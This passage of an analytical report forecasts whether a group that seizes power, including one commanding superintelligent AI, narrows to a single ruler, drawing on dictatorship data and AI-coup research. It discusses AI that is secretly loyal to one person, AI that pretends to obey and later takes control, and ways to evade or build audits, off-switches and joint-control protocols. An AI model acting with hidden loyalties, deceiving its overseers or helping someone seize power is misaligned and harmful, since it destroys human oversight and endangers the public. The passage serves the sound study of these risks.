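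The figure of 30 is only an illustration, but data from Geddes and colleagues put an upper limit on the real number. Each of their 280 regimes had one first ruler, and about 165 of these rulers lasted more than three years, so at most about 115 (coincidentally also 41 percent) had left by then.

The true figure must be lower than 41 percent. Some of the 280 regimes began before 1946, so the data don't cover their first rulers' early years, and others began too close to 2010 to show whether their first rulers would last. If excluding these regimes removed 40 from the total, for example, 75 of the remaining 240 first rulers would have left early, or 31 percent. It therefore seems reasonable to assume 30 percent, with 41 percent as the upper limit.

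| Three years after the seizure of power | If 30 percent have gone | If 41 percent have gone |
|---|---|---|
| First ruler gone | 30 | 41 |
| In office, no more powerful | 41 | 35 |
| In office, more powerful | 29 | 24 |

The table counts rulers as "gone" whether they died, left by agreement or were removed by their allies, because none of them is still on the way to sole rule. This includes any who gained power before they fell, as Moussa Dadis Camara did in Guinea.

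Figures for all dictators would be misleading here because they include later rulers, who may have come in through a reshuffle and so lack the early protection that Sudduth and Bell found. The median ruler in Svolik's data lasted only three and a half years, by McGovern's calculation, and 40 of the 149 rulers who took office from 1990 onwards lasted less than a year.

The correction assumes that the 41 percent rate covers only rulers who survived the three years. If it already includes those who fell, 41 percent is the right forecast for a new regime, and the rate among survivors would be higher, up to 59 percent (41 out of 70) if none of the fallen rulers had gained power first. The 28 percent rate for large gains is not ambiguous in this way, because it covers only rulers who lasted more than three years. Counting the 30 percent who fell lowers it to about 20 percent, or probably somewhat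 more for first rulers alone.

### What the fallen rulers would have done

A forecaster who drops the rulers who fell and keeps the 41 percent is assuming that those rulers would have gained power as often as the others if they had stayed. There is one reason to think they would have gained it more often, and another to think they would have gained it less often.

In Svolik's model, allies remove a ruler because they believe he is grabbing power. If they are usually right, the removed rulers were the most ambitious ones. Suppose all 30 removed rulers in the example had tried to grab power. Then 59 of the 100 rulers tried and 29 succeeded, so about twice as many rulers wanted to dominate as managed to. If something weakened the allies' ability to punish attempts, more attempts would succeed.

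Geddes and colleagues disagree with Svolik about where the bargain between a ruler and his armed allies breaks down. A military ruler can make his own promises believable, for instance by retiring from active duty so that he no longer controls other officers' careers. His allies' promise not to overthrow him as long as he shares power is less reliable, because in a divided army the generals around him can't answer for the captains below them. Samuel Doe took Liberia with seventeen men, and sixteen non-commissioned officers carried out the 1980 coup in Suriname. Dahomey's second military government tried to prevent such a coup by bringing captains, lieutenants and non-commissioned officers into the inner circle, but other officers overthrew it after two years.

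If removals often happen this way, many rulers were sharing power when they fell, and we can infer little about their ambitions from their removal. Such removals also give the next ruler less reason to share power if he believes that sharing won't protect him.

Both accounts suggest that early falls are more common in some groups than in others. This affects each group's starting rate, which was 32 percent for first rulers with an older party and 54 percent for those with a badly divided army. Sudduth and Bell estimate that the odds of removal by colleagues are about twice as high for military rulers as for civilian ones, and about half as high with a ruling party as without one. Suppose, using invented figures, that 45 percent of rulers with divided armies fall within three years, but only 15 percent of those with an older party. The corrected rates would be 0.55 × 54, or about 30 percent,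 for divided armies and 0.85 × 32, or about 27 percent, for older parties.

Most of the gap disappears after the correction. A divided army makes it easier for a ruler to dominate if he survives, but it also makes him less likely to survive. The type of group may therefore matter less than the uncorrected rates imply for a forecast made on the day of the coup, though it matters as much as before for one made three years later with the same ruler still in charge.

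### How precise the rate is

Even if every case is coded correctly, a rate from a limited number of cases is uncertain. With 165 first rulers, the standard error of the 41 percent is

√(0.41 × 0.59 / 165) ≈ 0.038

and going two standard errors either way gives a range of about 33 to 49 percent. The 165 is itself inferred from Geddes and colleagues' other counts. If 30 percent of first rulers leave early, the range for the corrected rate is 23 to 34 percent. If 41 percent do, it is 20 to 29 percent.

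These ranges are probably too narrow. The formula treats each regime as an independent case, but coups and independence movements came in waves, and neighbouring regimes often shared foreign patrons. It also doesn't account for mistakes in judging who gained power. A forecaster shouldn't give much weight to the difference between 27 and 31 percent.

### When a removal starts the process again

In 1952 a group of young Egyptian officers overthrew the monarchy and invited a respected senior general, Muhammad Naguib, to lead the new government. Two years later Colonel Gamal Abdel Nasser, who had led the plot, ousted him. Counting only first rulers puts Egypt among the groups that removed theirs, but Nasser then governed until his death in 1970.

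Geddes and colleagues find that when a coup changes the ruler but not the regime, it replaces one military dictator with another 85 percent of the time. The new ruler's allies have just shown that they can remove a ruler. The odds of removal by colleagues hardly decline over time for rulers who come to power this way or through a crisis appointment. But the new ruler may benefit from the brief opening that Koga describes after any coup.

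By a rough calculation, counting any ruler of the regime, rather than only the first, would raise the rate from 29 percent to between 31 and 35 percent. This assumes that each successor gets three years of his own, and that about half of early exits leave the regime in place, as exits in general do. In the example, 15 of the 30 fallen rulers would then have a successor from the same regime. Those successors add 2 cases per 100 regimes if they gain power at the 13 percent rate estimated earlier for large gains by later rulers, and 6 if they do as well as first rulers.

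## How control of superintelligence would change the allies' position

Nasser could oust Naguib because enough Egyptian officers were willing to follow him. Every rate cited so far comes from regimes like Egypt's, where a ruler needed people to fight, spy and keep accounts for him, some of whom were loyal first to his allies. A group that ruled through superintelligent AI might not need such people. Some causes of narrowing to one ruler would then grow stronger, while others might disappear.

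### When a ruler no longer needs people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the main argument for expecting more narrowing. It argues that even a dictator depends on soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out his decisions and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them can refuse. AI that did all their jobs and obeyed only one person would end this dependence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a dictator's supporters. He needs a coalition to administer the state and prevent uprisings, but he would not need one if AI that followed his commands could perform the state's key functions.

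States that live on oil income are a partial precedent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which is mainly about citizens, notes that such governments can pay less attention to the public because they don't rely on its taxes. But their rulers still depend on their generals, and they spend some of the money on keeping elites and the army loyal. AI soldiers could end a ruler's dependence on generals too.

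What allies can demand from a ruler depends on their chance of removing him, which has always depended on other people with weapons. If the ruler alone commands the AI that does the fighting, that chance is close to zero from the first day, and the allies can demand almost nothing. In Svolik's account, a ruler becomes this secure only after several power grabs, any of which might get him overthrown, but a sole commander of superintelligent AI would not need to make them.

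He might also become sole ruler while leaving few of the usual traces. He would have no need to purge officers, create a presidential guard or found a party, so a researcher looking for the eight signs in the personalism index could miss the change. His allies might keep their titles and weekly meetings, and he might go on consulting them out of habit or affection, but he would still rule alone because none of them could stop him.

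AI soldiers that obeyed their commanders would also remove the danger of a coup by junior officers whom their generals can't control. This would make a sole commander safer. But if several members of the group shared command, it would help them keep a bargain, since each could promise not to attack the others without worrying that subordinates would attack anyway.

A ruler might not need to automate the whole army. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh's argument that soldiers mostly want to end up on the winning side, so plotters succeed by convincing the army that everyone else has already accepted the coup. Davidson thinks one person could seize power with 10 percent of the military's AI systems if the other 90 percent were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. Similarly, an ally in a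 ruling coalition could formally control most of the military AI systems and still lose if his systems did nothing while the ruler's acted.

Davidson thinks it could be hard, and perhaps impossible, to make all of a military's AI systems obey one person, because there would be hundreds of different systems in different kinds of equipment, and contractors and security staff would be checking the designs for foreign tampering. Until someone gains that control, a ruler would still need engineers and officers, and allies with influence over those people would keep some influence over him.

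### What the allies can see, and how quickly

Past rulers gained much of their power by stealth, which AI could make either harder or easier.

Acting in secret would be harder if the group kept reliable records of how each member used its AI. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers log and review AI use, and that AI systems alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. They also suggest storing a digital fingerprint of each trained model in several places, so that people can later check whether anyone has changed the model. These measures are meant to protect democracies, but a junta could adopt them to protect its own members, who would then have safeguards that Kérékou's colleagues lacked.

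A ruler with sole access to the most capable systems would also get better strategic advice than his allies and could watch them more closely than any secret police force could. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* raises the possibility of AI that appears to serve everyone but is secretly loyal to one person or a small group. Coalition members could then believe they shared control until their first disagreement. Any who had relied on that AI for advice might have been following the ruler's plan for months. Methods of detecting hidden loyalties should also improve, and Davidson and colleagues don't claim to know whether detection will outpace concealment.

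Speed is a more certain problem. Hadshar told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025 that today's checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed, and may not work at the speed of AI. She and her co-authors estimate that an AI system could do a month's or even a year's worth of human thinking in a day. At that rate, each copy working for the ruler could do seven months' to seven years' worth between weekly council meetings. A first ruler's allies already tend to be slow to recognize what he is doing. AI advisers could help them learn faster, but only if the advisers were as good as the ruler's and actually worked for the allies.

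### AI as the missing enforcer

The best argument for less narrowing is that AI could make a dictator keep his promises to his allies, which no court or police force can do. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that people who disagree about their goals could jointly design AI systems to pursue a compromise, and then give those systems enough military power to enforce it. They are writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

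After a group seizes power, the ruler and his allies might agree on a compromise that specifies each member's share of the income, which decisions need everyone's consent, and how the group can dismiss the ruler. The allies would no longer have to threaten a rebellion whenever they suspected him of cheating, because the AI would check whether he had cheated and impose the agreed penalty.

Much of *AGI and Lock-in* is about how such an institution could stay faithful to its original instructions. It could store many copies of them in different places, with error correction to prevent small changes from building up. If a new situation arose, it could restart an AI system in its original state and ask it for a judgment. Several systems with different experience could vote on hard cases, so that a random change in one wouldn't matter. *AGI and Lock-in* claims that all this is feasible for perhaps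 millions of years, but not that anyone is likely to do it.

But the same techniques that could make a power-sharing agreement last would equally well preserve the rule of one member who had broken it. Finnveden and colleagues also observe that if a regime automated its critical functions, its essential supporters could no longer overthrow it in a coup.

Fin Moorhouse examines enforcement in more detail in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). His main case is a deal between the United States and China, though he says the reasoning could also apply to companies, coalitions or individuals. He considers three ways in which AI might hold the parties to a deal:

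- Each side could hand the decision to retaliate to an AI system that would punish a breach even when punishment no longer served its builders' interests.
- Each could install a system able to damage its own side if that side cheated.
- They could jointly build an impartial army, run by AI bound to the terms of the deal and strong enough to deter both.

Moorhouse argues that nobody could have built such an army before, because whoever captured it would have won everything. He thinks AI might change this if designers could make its motives tamper-proof and easy to verify. He is unsure whether any of these methods would work but is "more hopeful than not".

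Researchers have also studied AI that would refuse certain orders. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi propose agents that would carry out a government's instructions except where these would breach a designated treaty. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call AI that obeys the law a plausibly desirable technology. Either kind of AI could protect a ruler's allies if it refused an order to arrest them. But in a dictatorship the ruler often makes the law. AI that followed whatever law was in force would protect his allies only until he changed it, so the AI would have to put their agreement ahead of his decrees.

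The obvious objection to all these proposals is that **whoever can alter the enforcer holds the power**. An AI system can protect five people's shares only as long as none of them can retrain it, replace it or change its instructions. Moorhouse concedes part of this, acknowledging that one side may be unable to verify what the other's enforcement system really does, and that either side has a strong reason to break the deal once it becomes confident it could win outright. A reader commenting on Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of his paper, objected that powerful parties have often broken their agreements when the balance of power shifted. Hadshar told Qureshi that AI might enforce deals permanently, but that it isn't clear this will be technically possible.

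Even an enforcer that nobody could alter would need to interpret the agreement, for example if the agreement lets the ruler act alone in an emergency and he declares one. Davidson and colleagues discuss this problem for AI that follows laws or written rules, and they find a danger in every solution. If the AI follows the intentions of whoever wrote the text, the writer gets too much power. If it defers to a committee, the committee can stage a coup. If it relies on its own reading, someone may find a loophole that nobody anticipated. They recommend testing the AI in advance on a huge number of strange cases, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

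AI enforcement therefore looks most promising for people who start with roughly equal control and expect a fight to leave them worse off. It offers much less to the allies of a ruler who already commands the AI. He would have to agree to build something that could stop him, and he would have little reason to agree unless he still needed something from them.

### Whether abundance would make sharing easier

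Rulers also drop allies to keep the allies' share of the spoils for themselves. If superintelligence made the group enormously rich, that share might not be worth a fight.

Moorhouse gives an example with two sides that each have an even chance of total victory. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each side cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls, so the value of x units is log x. The gamble is then worth

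½ log 10,000 + ½ log 1 = log 100

which is no better than being certain of 100 units. A deal to share equally would give each side 5,000.

The same method shows how much difference greater wealth would make inside a coalition of five. Suppose a member can accept a fifth of the total, W, or try to take all of it and be left with 1 unit if he fails. He does better by fighting if his chance of winning is above

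log(W/5) / log W

| Total to divide | Equal share | Fights if his chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 65 percent |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 83 percent |
| 10,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 90 percent |

Abundance makes members more cautious because it raises the chance of winning they would need before trying to take everything. That threshold never reaches 100 percent, since a member who is certain to win gains by taking everything, however rich the group already is. Abundance would therefore do a lot to stabilize a group in which any member could lose a fight, but it would do almost nothing to restrain a member who alone commanded the superintelligence.

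The argument also assumes that each extra unit matters less than the one before. That is plausible for houses and holidays, but someone who wanted to spread a religion across the galaxy might value twice the resources twice as much. In the 10,000-unit example, he would fight if his chance of winning were above about 20 percent. There is also only one top position, however much wealth there is, and people who join coups presumably care about position more than most people do.

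Abundance also wouldn't remove fear, since a ruler may want more power to stay alive. A rich group could promise its losers a safe and comfortable retirement, and an AI enforcer might make the promise believable. The ruler would then have less to fear from sharing power, but trying to take all of it would also be less risky. If losers kept 100 units instead of 1 in the 10,000-unit example, the chance of winning needed to justify fighting would fall from 83 to 65 percent.

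### Why old juntas may tell us little either way

Both sides of this argument assume that members of a group that seized power using AI would behave roughly like members of a junta. But they may come from AI companies or elected governments, and so may behave differently.

There are few known cases of companies seizing power for themselves. Davidson told AXRP that the best-known examples are American firms operating in poor countries, such as the fruit company that arranged a military coup to protect its business. He knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to take over a state. It is hard to say which historical group a company's leadership most resembles. The company would already have an organization and an established way of making decisions before the seizure, which usually goes with less narrowing in Geddes and colleagues' data. But the chief executive may be the one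 who makes those decisions, and Davidson thinks AI companies' chief executives face few effective checks in practice.

An elected government would bring its own party, ministers and legal habits. Some of its members might expect to be consulted, as the leaders of an old ruling party would, while others may owe their jobs entirely to the president. The distinction between united and divided groups still seems relevant, but researchers measured it using officers' ranks and the age of parties, which would mean little in a company.

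Superintelligence could also change why groups form. Plotters have usually recruited one another because each needed the others' soldiers, but someone who already commanded the AI wouldn't need to recruit anybody. Such a coup would start with sole rule, so it would never appear in a count of groups that narrowed. If several powerful people did take over together, that might be because each controlled something the others lacked. Groups might then be more evenly balanced than the argument about a sole commander suggests, although some members could be there only as friends or public figureheads.

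Another difficulty is that the historical data are measured in years. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, a company's AI invents years' worth of technology in months, and then the company's chief executive seizes power. Conflicts within such a group might be over in weeks, or might take place before the seizure, when members decide who can give the AI orders, so a three-year count starting at the coup could miss them entirely.

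With superintelligence, a ruler could stay in power far longer than any dictator so far. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that abolishing ageing would have kept the average dictator in power for only four more years, because most lost office for other reasons first. If AI removed those reasons, ageing would become one of the few remaining limits on a ruler's time in power, and advanced medicine might remove that too.

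The AI might also be only pretending to obey, a possibility with no counterpart in the dictatorship data. Davidson and colleagues note that people could stage a successful coup with AI that was deceiving them and later lose power to it. Forecasting which human would end up in charge requires assuming that this doesn't happen.

No group has controlled superintelligence yet, so nobody can settle the disagreement by counting cases. But we can say which fact about a future case would matter most.

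### Who can instruct, alter or shut off the AI

The allies' position would depend mainly on who could instruct, alter or shut off the AI at the moment of seizure. *Instructing* it means giving it orders it will carry out. *Altering* it means retraining or replacing it, including to change whose orders it follows. *Shutting it off* means stopping it from acting, no matter whose orders it is following.

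The moment matters because anyone with full control at that point could rewrite the rules afterwards. Different people may hold the three abilities. For example, a five-member council might have to approve every order while one member's engineers could still retrain the system. Because that member could have them remove the approval requirement, he would be the real ruler even if he never gave an order alone.

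The power to shut the AI off is more limited but could still protect allies. Davidson and colleagues suggest a hard-wired remote off-switch for autonomous weapons that doesn't depend on the AI's judgment. If the allies held such a switch, a commander couldn't safely turn the weapons on them. But using it might disarm the whole regime and leave the allies facing the public they had just helped to overpower. A commander who expected them to hesitate could risk attacking them, or have the switch removed while they were still deciding.

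Hadshar told Qureshi that auditing AI for hidden loyalties makes it harder for a company to stage a coup, but could also prevent a well-meaning company from secretly keeping the ability to deactivate systems that a government was abusing.

Outsiders currently have limited access to the most advanced models. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, an American executive order of June 2026 directs agencies to design a voluntary framework that would give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before their release. The order rejects mandatory licensing. Testing a model gives much less control than being able to retrain it or switch it off, and access tied to a release date could miss a model that a company kept for itself. If a group inside an AI company seized power soon, the company's internal permissions might determine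 which members of the group started out in control.

Three simple arrangements show how much the answer could vary.

| Arrangement | Can allies stop an order they oppose? | How one member could come to rule alone |
|---|---|---|
| One commander | No | He already does |
| Joint control | Yes, if enough of them withhold approval | He gains emergency powers or the private ability to retrain the AI |
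| Separate systems | Only by force or the threat of it | His systems outgrow or disable the others' |

If the superintelligence obeys one person, his allies depend on his goodwill. They could still try to persuade him, or to kill him if his guards let them near. A head of state might gain this control openly. Davidson imagines a government rushing to deploy military AI during a confrontation with a rival power, while its leader insists that the machines obey him as commander-in-chief. Company executives would probably have to hide what they were doing, which Davidson thinks is technically harder and more likely to be discovered. In either case, the allies' best chance to object would come before the AI was deployed, when they might not yet see the leader as a threat.

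Under **joint control**, the AI acts only on orders that several people have approved. Davidson and colleagues propose this for large groups of autonomous weapons. They would require more approvals for larger changes of objective and possibly let a court veto unlawful orders. Similar rules would have to cover retraining. They suggest, for example, that different teams control different stages of development and that several people review all the code.

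The number of members who must approve an order greatly affects both their security and the group's ability to act. If any three members of a five-member group can give orders, three can expel the other two, and then two of the remaining three may be able to expel the third. If all five have to approve, nobody can be expelled against his will, but the group may be unable to act in a crisis. If each member is reachable and willing to approve a necessary order 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five will approve it only 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵), whereas at least three will do so 99 percent of the time.

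A group that feared an uprising or a foreign attack would be tempted to require fewer approvals, or to let one member act alone in emergencies. That member would have sole command until the emergency ended, and he might be the one who decided when it was over. Joint control is safest where the group can respond to an attack under rules agreed in advance, without giving anyone a general power to command.

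With **separate systems**, each member has his own AI, much as officers in a junta have their own regiments. Davidson and colleagues propose a version for ordinary militaries, in which lower-ranking officers each control a small group of weapons and senior commanders must work through them. Davidson told AXRP that systems from two developers could also check each other for hidden loyalties, or one could operate a robot while the other could shut it down.

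This arrangement is the closest of the three to the historical cases, because the allies can still fight, but it may be harder to keep stable. Moorhouse says a balance of this kind requires that each side can observe the other's strength, that no single breach can be decisive, and that both care enough about the future to keep cooperating. He worries that someone could secretly build up the technology needed to break away. Small differences in growth rates would also add up quickly. If two members started with equal AI capacity, and one's doubled every four weeks while the other's doubled every five, the first would have four times as much as the second after 40 weeks.

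The members' AI systems would also have to be technically independent. If they all came from the same developer, they might share weaknesses, and the first member to discover them could disable the others' systems. A group drawn from a single company would probably start with this problem.

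## Making a forecast for a group that controls superintelligence

Suppose five people have taken over a country with the help of superintelligent AI, and a forecaster wants to know the chance that one of them will be ruling alone three years later. The forecaster can take a starting estimate from past dictatorships and raise or lower it based on arguments about AI, but nobody has measured how large those adjustments should be. The calculation should go in steps so that readers can see which numbers come from data and which are guesses. All the guesses below are marked as illustrative.

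### Fixing the outcome and the date

The forecast "one member will come to dominate" is too vague to check. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, examined old long-range forecasts and found that many were worded too imprecisely to assess. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) describes a useful standard, the clairvoyance test. Someone who could see the future should be able to answer the forecasting question without asking what it means.

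A version of the question that comes closer to passing is whether, three years after the seizure of power, one person can give the AI orders that the other members can't block, even acting together, and they can't remove him. This still leaves open how to count a member who alone commanded the AI from the first day. A forecaster worried about one-man rule should count that case, but a forecaster who wants to know how often partners get pushed out should not, because nobody lost power to him after the seizure. The question also has to specify whether sole rule must exist on the third anniversary or only at some point before it, and whether a second ruler counts. It also needs a rule for the case where the AI was deceiving everyone and takes control itself, leaving no human as sole ruler.

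Even a precise question may be impossible to resolve, because outsiders may never learn who can retrain the group's AI. A forecaster can add a second question about something more visible, such as whether any of the five has lost his post.

### Choosing a starting range

None of the historical rates measures sole rule. About 41 percent of first rulers gained some power over their allies in three years. That share is probably about 29 percent after allowing for those who lost power early. With the same adjustment, about 20 percent made large gains.

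The forecaster has to guess the rate of sole rule, which is lower than the rate of large gains. If half of the rulers who made large gains ended up beyond their allies' control, the rate of sole rule would be 10 percent. The half is only an illustration, and there are no data to rule out a quarter or three-quarters.

Forecasters should state the definition of whichever rate they pick whenever they cite it, because "41 percent" on its own sounds like the chance of an unchecked dictator.

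### Adjusting the odds

The next step is to move the starting number up or down for whatever makes this group different. It is easier to do this with odds than with percentages, since tripling 41 percent would give an impossible 123 percent. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds = p / (1 − p)

A probability of 41 percent is equivalent to odds of 0.41 / 0.59, or about 0.69. Tripling the odds gives 2.08, which is a probability of 2.08 / (1 + 2.08), or 68 percent. Dividing the original odds by three gives 0.23, which is a probability of 19 percent.

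The same adjustments to the other starting points give the results below. All the multipliers are illustrative.

| What the starting rate measures | Start | Odds divided by 3 | Odds times 3 | Odds times 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any gain in power, not corrected for early falls | 41% | 19% | 68% | 87% |
| Any gain in power, corrected | 29% | 12% | 55% | 80% |
| Large gain in power, corrected | 20% | 8% | 43% | 71% |
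| Sole rule (illustrative start) | 10% | 4% | 25% | 53% |

The odds implied by the three starting rates that come from data differ by less than a factor of three. The multipliers in the table differ by a factor of thirty, and a thoughtful person could defend any of them. Someone who expects one member to command the AI soldiers will choose a large multiplier, while someone who expects AI to enforce the group's agreement will choose one below one. **The forecast therefore depends mostly on the multiplier, for which there are no data.** Better coding of old juntas would improve only the starting rate, which matters less.

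A forecaster can also easily count the same reason more than once. AI soldiers that don't mutiny, AI surveillance that exposes plots, and better advice for the ruler all matter for the same reason, which is that they leave his allies unable to threaten him. Once his soldiers can't be turned against him, knowing about plots early adds little to his safety. A forecaster who treated the three as separate, and multiplied the odds by three, two, and two, would multiply them by twelve in total and raise the probability from 29 percent to 83 percent.

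A forecaster who can't decide whether AI makes narrowing to one ruler more or less likely should average the resulting probabilities, not the multipliers. Dividing the odds by three lowers a 29 percent chance to 12 percent, and tripling them raises it to 55 percent. With equal weights, the average is 34 percent. Because that is close to 29 percent, reporting it alone could wrongly suggest that AI makes no difference. The forecaster should also publish the 12 and 55 percent estimates and say that he doesn't know which is right.

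### How much to trust the old cases

Reference class forecasting, which means forecasting from the record of similar cases, has a good reputation, earned mostly on building projects. It goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) explains that the forecaster moves his best guess towards the average for similar projects and widens his range of uncertainty to match theirs, without trying to predict the particular events that will affect the project. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) holds that this "outside view" is much more likely to be realistic than an equally skilful forecast built from the details of the case, except when the outcome is extreme and outside all historical precedent.

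A group that controls superintelligence could be such an exception. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a forecast based on past cases is accurate only to the extent that the process that produced those cases resembles the one behind the new case. Car insurers can tolerate estimates that vary by perhaps 20 percent depending on which drivers they compare. The essay finds no usable reference class for human extinction caused by AI.

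Hundreds of groups have seized power and then had to divide it, so we can estimate how often one member ends up ruling alone. But that rate applies to a group that controls superintelligence only to the extent that its members can still threaten one another. If one member commands all the AI, the rate is almost no use for predicting whether he will rule alone.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo distinguishes reference classes, which need a fairly large sample and a close resemblance to the new case, from analogies, which are looser comparisons. By that standard, the dictatorships since 1946 are a reference class for next year's military coup, but only an analogy for a group with superintelligence. Kokotajlo accepts analogies, but he objects when people use the good reputation of reference classes to justify weaker methods, and then combine an "outside"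 and an "inside" estimate using intuitive weights.

Calling the forecast a personal judgment doesn't avoid the reference class problem. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that subjective probabilities have their own version of it, because the probability of an event can change with how one classifies it. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* finds that statistical tools can reduce the problem when someone makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single case. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) denies that it is really a problem. Forecasters need to publish the class they chose along with the number, whether or not they settle this dispute.

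Long-range forecasting has a mixed record. Tetlock and colleagues examined predictions that specialists and non-specialists had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists in nuclear proliferation predicted which countries would declare nuclear weapons better than non-specialists did. Over 10 and 25 years, they also clearly beat a rule that repeated the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance. On secession and border changes, specialists did no better than other people, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast as for nuclear weapons. The samples were small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997.

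Forecasters who understand mechanisms can evidently do better than a base rate, at least in some fields. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly and have known causes. The base rate also depended on which countries they considered plausible candidates. Five changes in 42 country questions gave a base rate of 12 percent over 25 years, and adding countries like Iceland and Fiji would have lowered it.

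AI has been harder to predict. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a tournament the institute held in 2022. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests, gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to the AI results that later occurred on four benchmarks, while specialists gave 24.6 percent. But both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so simply predicting faster change would not have fixed all their errors. Accuracy on the early questions had almost no relationship with how large people thought the long-run risks were, so a good record over three years isn't evidence for one person's multiplier over another's.

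*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) tries to build starting rates for outcomes at least as unprecedented as this one. It uses reference classes such as the arrival of newly intelligent species, past inventions and defective products. Depending on how these classes are combined, the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Critics call this "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that supports its view. Freitas-Groff replies that the range is still informative because it shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or a low number. He also favors updating from the starting rate by the odds ratio that each further argument implies.

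For a ruling group, the most useful way to combine the two kinds of reasoning is probably to let the mechanism decide where the old rate applies. Let c be the chance that one member alone commands the AI from the start, in which case sole rule is certain. In all other cases, use the illustrative historical rate of 10 percent. The overall chance is then

c + (1 − c) × 0.10

| Chance that one member commands the AI from the start (illustrative) | Chance of sole rule within three years | Equivalent multiplier on the 10 percent odds |
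|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | about 2 |
| 30% | 37% | about 5 |
| 60% | 64% | 16 |

This replaces an unexplained multiplier with a question people can investigate, since they may be able to tell from a company's access rules or an army's chain of command who could give the AI orders. The 10 percent for the remaining cases should be lower if the group has an enforcer that nobody can alter, and higher if one member's systems are growing faster than the others'.

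### Why the horizon matters

A small yearly chance becomes a large one if the group governs for long enough. If f is the chance of an event each year, and the chance stays the same whatever happened in earlier years, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T

A 2 percent chance each year compounds to 18 percent over ten years and 64 percent over fifty. Tetlock and colleagues note that people often take shortcuts instead, such as adding the yearly chances, which would give 100 percent after fifty years, or averaging them, which would give 2 percent. People more often underestimate than overestimate how fast risk accumulates.

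In dictatorships, the yearly chance doesn't stay the same. First rulers gain power about three times as fast in their first three years as in the next seven. It is therefore also easy to make the opposite mistake, because compounding a three-year rate over decades gives a forecast that is far too confident, as these illustrative figures show.

| Yearly chance of narrowing to sole rule | Within 3 years | Within 10 years | Within 50 years |
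|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent throughout | 6% | 18% | 64% |
| 10 percent throughout | 27% | 65% | over 99% |
| 10 percent for three years, then 1 percent | 27% | 32% | 55% |

The second and third rows have the same chance after three years, but after ten years the chance is twice as high in the second row. A forecaster with only early data can't tell which row applies.

The decline has two possible explanations, with different implications for AI. Allies may learn to defend themselves, in which case a group facing an unfamiliar technology might stay in the dangerous early period longer. Or the fragile groups may narrow to one ruler first, leaving the sturdier ones, so that the average chance of narrowing would fall even if no group became safer.

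### When sole rule can end

The figures so far give the chance that a group reaches sole rule at some point, not the chance that it is under sole rule on a particular date. The two can differ because power can spread out again, as it did in Stalin's last years.

A model with two states is enough to show the effect. Each year, a group that shares power has a chance n of narrowing to one ruler, and a group under one ruler has a chance w of widening again. If s is the share of groups under sole rule this year, next year's share is

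s(1 − w) + (1 − s)n

Over time, the proportion of groups under sole rule settles at n / (n + w), where n is the yearly chance of narrowing and w the yearly chance of widening. At that point, as many groups narrow each year as widen. If both chances are 5 percent, the proportion is one half. If narrowing stays at 5 percent but widening falls to 0.5 percent, it is 0.05 / 0.055, or 91 percent. If all groups start out sharing power, the proportion under sole rule changes as follows, again using illustrative rates.

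| Yearly chance of narrowing and of widening | After 3 years | After 10 years | After 50 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 14% | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% and 0.5% | 14% | 39% | 86% | 91% |
| 20% and 5% | 46% | 75% | 80% | 80% |

In the second row, sole rule arrives no sooner than in the first, but it lasts 200 years on average instead of 20. After three years the two rows look the same. AI could have this effect by keeping a sole ruler alive and in office, even if it didn't help anyone push out his partners. In the third row, narrowing is four times as fast, but in the long run fewer groups are under sole rule than in the second row.

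The widening rate is the chance that a sole ruler dies or loses office in a given year, multiplied by the chance that his successor has to share power. If the first is 10 percent and the second is 50 percent, widening occurs at 5 percent a year. Dictators average 8.8 years in office, which implies a yearly chance of leaving of about 11 percent, though sole rulers probably last longer than average. If better medicine and AI guards cut the chance of leaving to 1 percent, the widening rate falls to 0.5 percent a year.

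The second part can vary too. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda suggest that rulers who inherit power within a family can usually concentrate it sooner and with less risk of a backlash. Raúl Castro, who took over Cuba from his brother, made all four of the military moves they track. AI that kept obeying a dead ruler's instructions would make it even harder for his colleagues to recover their influence. AI that enforced a time limit on emergency powers would instead make widening more common than it has been.

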